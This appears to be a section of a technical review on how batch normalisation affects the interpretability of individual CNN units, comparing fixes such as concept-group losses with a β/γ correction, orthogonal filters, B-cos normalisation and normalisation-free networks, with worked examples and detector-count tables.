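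### Concept groups and the β/γ correction

Varshneya, Ledent and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interpretable Concept Groups in CNNs*, encourage a network to form interpretable units without telling it which concepts to look for. Before training, they divide each layer's filters into groups of equal size. Three terms in the loss then push each group towards a single concept:

- The group activation loss is lower when filters in the same group are active in the same places.
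- The spatial loss penalises activity far from the centre of a filter's active region.
- The block norm adds up the size of each group's weights, so that training can shrink whole groups. It replaces ordinary weight decay.

The first two terms depend on where each filter is active. Varshneya and colleagues take the filter's value a at each position, before the ReLU, and turn it into a number between 0 and 1:

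ψ = σ(P₁a/S + P₂)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, S is the filter's standard deviation over the mini-batch, and P₁ and P₂ are learned numbers that all filters in the network share. The loss for two filters is a soft version of 1 − IoU:

D = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ / (‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖)

where the double bars mean the sum of absolute values. If each filter is fully active at 100 positions and they share 50 of these, D is 200/300, or 0.67. This equals 1 − 50/150.

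BN complicates the formula for ψ. After standardisation, zero marks the channel's average instead of the point where ReLU begins to let values through. Varshneya and colleagues therefore replace a/S with

τ = x̂ + β/γ

where x̂ is the standardised value. The BN output is

y = γx̂ + β = γ(x̂ + β/γ) = γτ

so τ is the BN output divided by its gain. Since x̂ has a standard deviation of 1, y has a standard deviation of |γ|. For a positive gain, τ is therefore y divided by its own standard deviation, which is what the original formula computes in a network without BN.

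The correction restores the unit's switching point, because ReLU passes a value when x̂ exceeds −β/γ (again for a positive gain). The paper describes this step as a way of undoing BN, but τ does not recover the activation from before the layer, which would require the channel's original mean and standard deviation.

*Training-Time Batch Normalization Reshapes Local Partition Geometry in Piecewise-Affine Networks* (2026) explains why this ratio matters so much under BN. A constant added to a unit before BN has no effect, because BN subtracts it along with the mean. In a check on two small artificial datasets, changing this constant moved the switching boundaries of units without BN but not those of units with BN.

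Take the standardised values from the textbook example, with a gain of 2 and an offset of −1. The correction is then −1/2.

| Standardised value x̂ | BN output y | After ReLU | Corrected value τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.34 | −3.68 | 0 | −1.84 |
| −0.45 | −1.90 | 0 | −0.95 |
| 0.45 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.05 |
| 1.34 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 0.84 |

Doubling each value in the last column gives the BN output. In the third row, with P₁ = 10 and P₂ = 0, the uncorrected value of 0.45 gives ψ = 0.99, so the loss would treat the filter as active at a position where ReLU blocks it. The corrected value gives ψ = 0.38. Adjusting P₂ could not fix this for every filter, because all filters share P₂ but each has its own β/γ.

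The correction fails when the gain is negative. With a gain of −2 and an offset of 1, the ratio is still −0.5 and τ is unchanged, but the outputs are now 3.68, 1.90, 0.10 and −1.68. ReLU passes the first three and zeroes the fourth, which is the only one with a positive τ. The loss would then compare the places where the filter is inactive. Dividing y by |γ| instead of γ would fix this.

A gain near zero causes a different problem. With a gain of 0.01 and an offset of 1, the correction adds 100 to every value, so ψ is almost exactly 1 everywhere. Two such filters overlap perfectly without detecting anything, and the sigmoid is so flat there that the loss can barely change them. If the gain is exactly zero, the ratio is undefined, and the published formula does not handle this case. Mehta and colleagues found small gains in practice when they counted inactive filters.

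### Detector counts with concept groups

Varshneya and colleagues first tested the method on artificial images of coloured squares, circles and triangles. They trained the network only to detect whether a square was present. Its second layer had detectors for 14 of the 15 possible colours, shapes and combinations, compared with 10 under ordinary weight decay.

They then ran Network Dissection on AlexNets trained on Places365. The table shows the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer and the sum over all five layers, which counts a concept once for each layer that detects it.

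| Network and training | conv5 | Sum over five layers |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ordinary weight decay | 54 | 130 |
| AlexNet, block norm only | 69 | 173 |
| AlexNet, all three terms | 75 | 185 |
| AlexNet with BN, ordinary weight decay | 59 | 148 |
| AlexNet with BN, block norm only | 62 | 157 |
| AlexNet with BN, all three terms | 63 | 166 |

The full method added 18 detectors to the BN network and lowered its accuracy by 0.86 percentage points, from 51.32% to 50.46%. Half of the added detectors came from the block norm, which depends only on the weights, not on τ. The correction can therefore have contributed to at most the other nine. Its share is unknown because the paper doesn't include a BN network trained with the same losses but without β/γ.

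Varshneya and colleagues cite the 2017 finding that BN lowers interpretability as the reason for their correction. Surprisingly, their uncorrected BN baseline has more unique detectors than the plain AlexNet in four of the five layers and is level with it in the first. The paper does not comment on this.

These appear to be the only published numerical counts of unique detectors in AlexNets with and without BN, and they contradict the 2017 result. But this isn't a controlled replication, because there is only one network of each kind, and the researchers took their Places365 baselines from a public repository, so the two networks may have been trained differently. A gap of five detectors in conv5 could easily be chance. The result is still hard to reconcile with a large and general loss of detectors under BN, and in this case there was no visible loss for the correction to repair.

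The method raised the sum by 42% in the AlexNet without BN and by 12% in the BN network, so the network without BN ended up with the higher sum. BN may limit how effective these losses are, although the choice of settings could also explain the difference.

The gains were smaller on other networks. The sum rose from 315 to 332 in a VGG-16 trained on Places365, with no change in accuracy. It rose from 136 to 141 in AlexNet and from 259 to 266 in VGG-16 when these were trained on ImageNet. The paper reports a loss of accuracy of less than 1% in each case, but its figures show losses of 1.21 and 1.24 percentage points for the two ImageNet networks.

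### Orthogonal filters

Another way to change the units without modifying BN is to make the filters less alike. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that the filters of a ResNet34 respond to more similar parts of the input in deeper layers. They added a penalty to the loss to reduce this redundancy, mainly to improve accuracy and make training more stable.

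Earlier methods wrote each filter as a list of weights, stacked these lists as the rows of a matrix K, and penalised the difference between KKᵀ and the identity matrix. This pushes every filter towards length 1 and every pair of filters towards a right angle, but it does not account for the way a convolution slides its filters across the image. For example, the one-dimensional filters (1, 0) and (0, 1) have length 1 and are at right angles, so the penalty is zero, but the second gives the same responses as the first, shifted by one position.

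Wang and colleagues therefore compare every filter with every other at each shift where they overlap:

loss = task loss + λ‖Conv(K, K) − I₀‖²

Conv(K, K) contains the products of all pairs of filters at all these shifts. The target I₀ is 1 for each filter paired with itself without a shift and 0 everywhere else. For the two example filters, the product is 1 at one shift for each order of the pair, so the new penalty is 1² + 1² = 2.

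The penalty does not whiten the layer, because filters at right angles can still produce correlated outputs. If two input channels have a correlation of 0.6 and each filter simply copies one of them, the filters are perfectly orthogonal and the outputs keep the correlation of 0.6. Nor does the penalty favour the units' own axes. For any rotation Q of the filters,

(QK)(QK)ᵀ = Q(KKᵀ)Qᵀ

and this equals the identity whenever KKᵀ does. The same holds with shifts. A set of filters that each detect one concept and a set of thorough mixtures of them can therefore have the same penalty, so any gain in interpretability must come about indirectly, for example by discouraging duplicates.

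Wang and colleagues ran Network Dissection on two ResNet34s trained on ImageNet, with and without the penalty. Both networks use BN.

| Group of layers | Plain ResNet34 | With the orthogonality penalty |
|---|---|---|
| conv2 | 6 | 6 |
| conv3 | 13 | 14 |
| conv4 | 47 | 57 |
| conv5 | 346 | 365 |

Wang and colleagues state that the orthogonal network has more unique detectors at each layer, but the numbers are equal at conv2. The term "unique detectors" is also misleading, because they define it as the number of channels with an IoU of at least 0.04, so ten channels that detect dogs would count ten times. The figures therefore can't show whether the network's less redundant filters cover more concepts, as one would hope. The detectors were, however, spread more evenly over the six categories of concept.

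The increase of 19 channels, out of 512 in the last group, is also small. If each channel passed or failed independently, the difference would have a standard error of about 15. Repeated training runs would show whether the increase is more than chance.

With the penalty, top-1 error on ImageNet fell from 26.70% to 25.87%. Training took 9% longer, but the network's size and speed at test time did not change. The penalty is therefore easy to add to a BN network, though its benefit for single units is unproven. Penalties on class selectivity are similarly easy to add, but class selectivity is a poor guide to what people see in a unit.

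### Wider layers

The MIT group's wider AlexNet, with 768 units in conv5 instead of 256, showed a clearer gain in unique detectors, but its accuracy was about half a percentage point lower. The network did not use BN, so the experiment does not show that extra width would make up for any loss of detectors under BN.

Widening the layer also does not necessarily make the average unit clearer, and it leaves three times as many units to examine. Concept groups raised the conv5 detector count in a plain AlexNet from 54 to 75 without adding units, so an architecture can gain detectors without being widened.

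### Batch normalisation without centring or offset

B-cos networks change BN itself. Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, replace the weighted sum that each unit computes with

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, w)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is the list of weights scaled to length 1 and cos(x, w) is the cosine of the angle between the input and the weights. With B = 2, an input of length 1 at 60 degrees to the weights gives 0.25 instead of 0.5, while an input in exactly the same direction still gives 1. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the patterns they respond to.

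For a given image, each B-cos layer multiplies its input by a matrix. The product of these matrices is a single matrix W(x) for the whole network, and the output is W(x)x. The score for each class is therefore a sum of contributions from the individual pixels.

Ordinary BN spoils this sum because at test time it adds a constant to every channel. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) calls this constant BN's effective bias:

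β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

For example, suppose a channel has a mean of 5, a variance of 5, a gain of 1 and an offset of 0. BN turns the value 8 into 3.58 − 2.24 = 1.34, and no pixel accounts for the −2.24. Böhle and colleagues remove both the offset and the subtraction of the mean, which leaves

y = γx / √(σ² + ε)

The value 8 now becomes 3.58, all of which comes from the input.

Böhle and colleagues found that, in small ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 with their biases left in, the missing constants made up most of the difference between the two highest class scores when the network used BN. The constants were not decisive when it used layer normalisation.

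This version of BN is therefore used to explain a whole network's decisions. Böhle and colleagues score the explanations by arranging images of nine different classes in a grid and measuring what share of the positive contribution to a class comes from that class's image. Their ResNet-50 scored 90.2%, compared with about 11% expected from random contributions.

Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, tested the BN change separately. They converted a trained ResNet-18 into a B-cos network, which scored 86.8% on the grid test with 71.5% accuracy on ImageNet. When they restored ordinary centring, the grid score fell to 28.8% and accuracy to 71.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, but variation between runs is unlikely to explain a 58-point drop.

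The grid test scores an explanation that leaves out BN's constants, so its score should fall when those constants return. This drop is therefore not evidence that centring makes units less interpretable. Network Dissection ignores such constants. Removing the centring could still change what units learn, because without mean subtraction or an offset, a unit followed by ReLU switches on at zero and can't adjust how often it is active through β.

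Nobody appears to have counted concept detectors in B-cos networks. Böhle and colleagues show examples of features in a DenseNet-121 that respond to bicycle wheels, red bird beaks and faces with headgear. They chose these from the features that contributed most to the network's decisions, so the examples are weak evidence about the average unit.

How much accuracy a network loses when BN's offset and centring are removed depends on the rest of the network. The B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the standard version. But when Böhle and colleagues trained standard networks without bias terms in their convolution and normalisation layers, accuracy fell by about 2.6 points in a ResNet-50 and 7.3 in a ResNet-101.

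### Other normalisers and none

Other normalisation layers differ from BN in which values share a mean and variance. Böhle and colleagues define five types, including one of their own, AllNorm:

| Normaliser | Values that share a mean and variance | Separate scale for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| BN | One channel, all images and positions | Yes |
| Instance normalisation | One channel, one image, all positions | Yes |
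| Layer normalisation | All channels and positions, one image | No |
| Position normalisation | All channels at one position of one image | No |
| AllNorm | Everything in the mini-batch | No |

AllNorm would be especially useful for testing why BN affects units. Like BN, it uses statistics from the whole batch, but it keeps the differences in scale between channels. If BN lowered the number of detectors and AllNorm with a shared gain left it unchanged, the separate scaling of channels would be the likely cause. No one seems to have made this count, and there is still no published score for a BN counterpart to the group-normalised ResNet-50 that Zimmermann and colleagues scored.

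Deep networks used to be much less accurate when trained without any normalisation. *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations* compared matched VGG-16s on CIFAR-10, and the version without BN was 6.6 points less accurate. It also needed a learning rate ten times lower, and its accuracy varied about three times as much between random starts.

Better training methods have removed this penalty, so large image classifiers no longer need BN for accuracy. *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization* (2021) introduced NFNets, which control the size of activations and gradients without BN. Trained without extra data, they reached 83.6% to 86.5% accuracy on ImageNet, depending on their size and training.

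It is unknown whether NFNets have clearer units. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) applied its method to NFNets, but the method explains predictions through groups of directions in a layer and does not score units. A comparison with an existing BN network would also have to account for other differences, such as the activation function, which affects how closely features line up with units. The NFNets in that paper use GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU.

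*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removes layer normalisation from language models up to the size of GPT-2 XL, because the normalisation makes a model harder to break down into separate parts. Removing BN from a trained image classifier would not bring this benefit, because BN's test-time arithmetic already folds into the neighbouring convolution without changing any activation. A fix for BN therefore has to act during training.

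No proposal from 2025 or 2026 appears to correct BN specifically to make single units more interpretable. Recent work more often leaves the network unchanged and looks for features that are easier to interpret than its units. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* used sparse autoencoders to test six vision transformers with 377 participants. Sparse autoencoders learn a new set of features from a layer's activations, with only a few features active at a time. If BN only mixes concepts across units, a sparse autoencoder might separate them again without retraining the classifier. Comparing the features it finds in networks trained with and without BN would test this.

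### Comparison of the fixes

The accuracy changes below come from different networks and datasets, so they show roughly how much each fix affects accuracy but can't be used to rank the fixes. A matched BN network has the same architecture, with ordinary BN and without the fix.

| Fix | What changes | Concept labels needed | Change in accuracy | Units scored against a matched BN network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
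| Concept groups with β/γ | Training loss; BN stays | No | −0.9 points (AlexNet with BN) | Yes, 148 to 166 unique detectors over five layers |
| Orthogonal filters | Training loss; BN stays | No | +0.8 points (ResNet34) | Yes, 346 to 365 detecting channels in conv5 |
| Wider conv5 | 768 units instead of 256; no fully connected layers | No | About −0.5 points (AlexNet) | No, neither network had BN |
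| B-cos normalisation | BN loses its offset and centring; units use B-cos | No | −0.2 points (ResNet-50) | No |
| Concept whitening | Whitening and a rotation replace one BN layer | Yes | −0.6 to +0.2 points (four networks) | Only for chosen concepts, by AUC |
| Group normalisation | Groups of channels in one image share statistics | No | No matched figure | No |
| No normalisation (NFNets) | Other controls on activations and gradients | No | No matched figure; up to 86.5% on ImageNet | No |

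Only concept groups and orthogonal filters have been tested by counting detectors in BN networks with and without the fix, and both gains are modest. Telling whether a fix restores lost detectors or adds new ones also requires untreated networks with and without BN, and only the concept-group study includes both. Its untreated BN network already had more detectors than the one without BN, so the 18 detectors gained with concept groups are better described as an addition.
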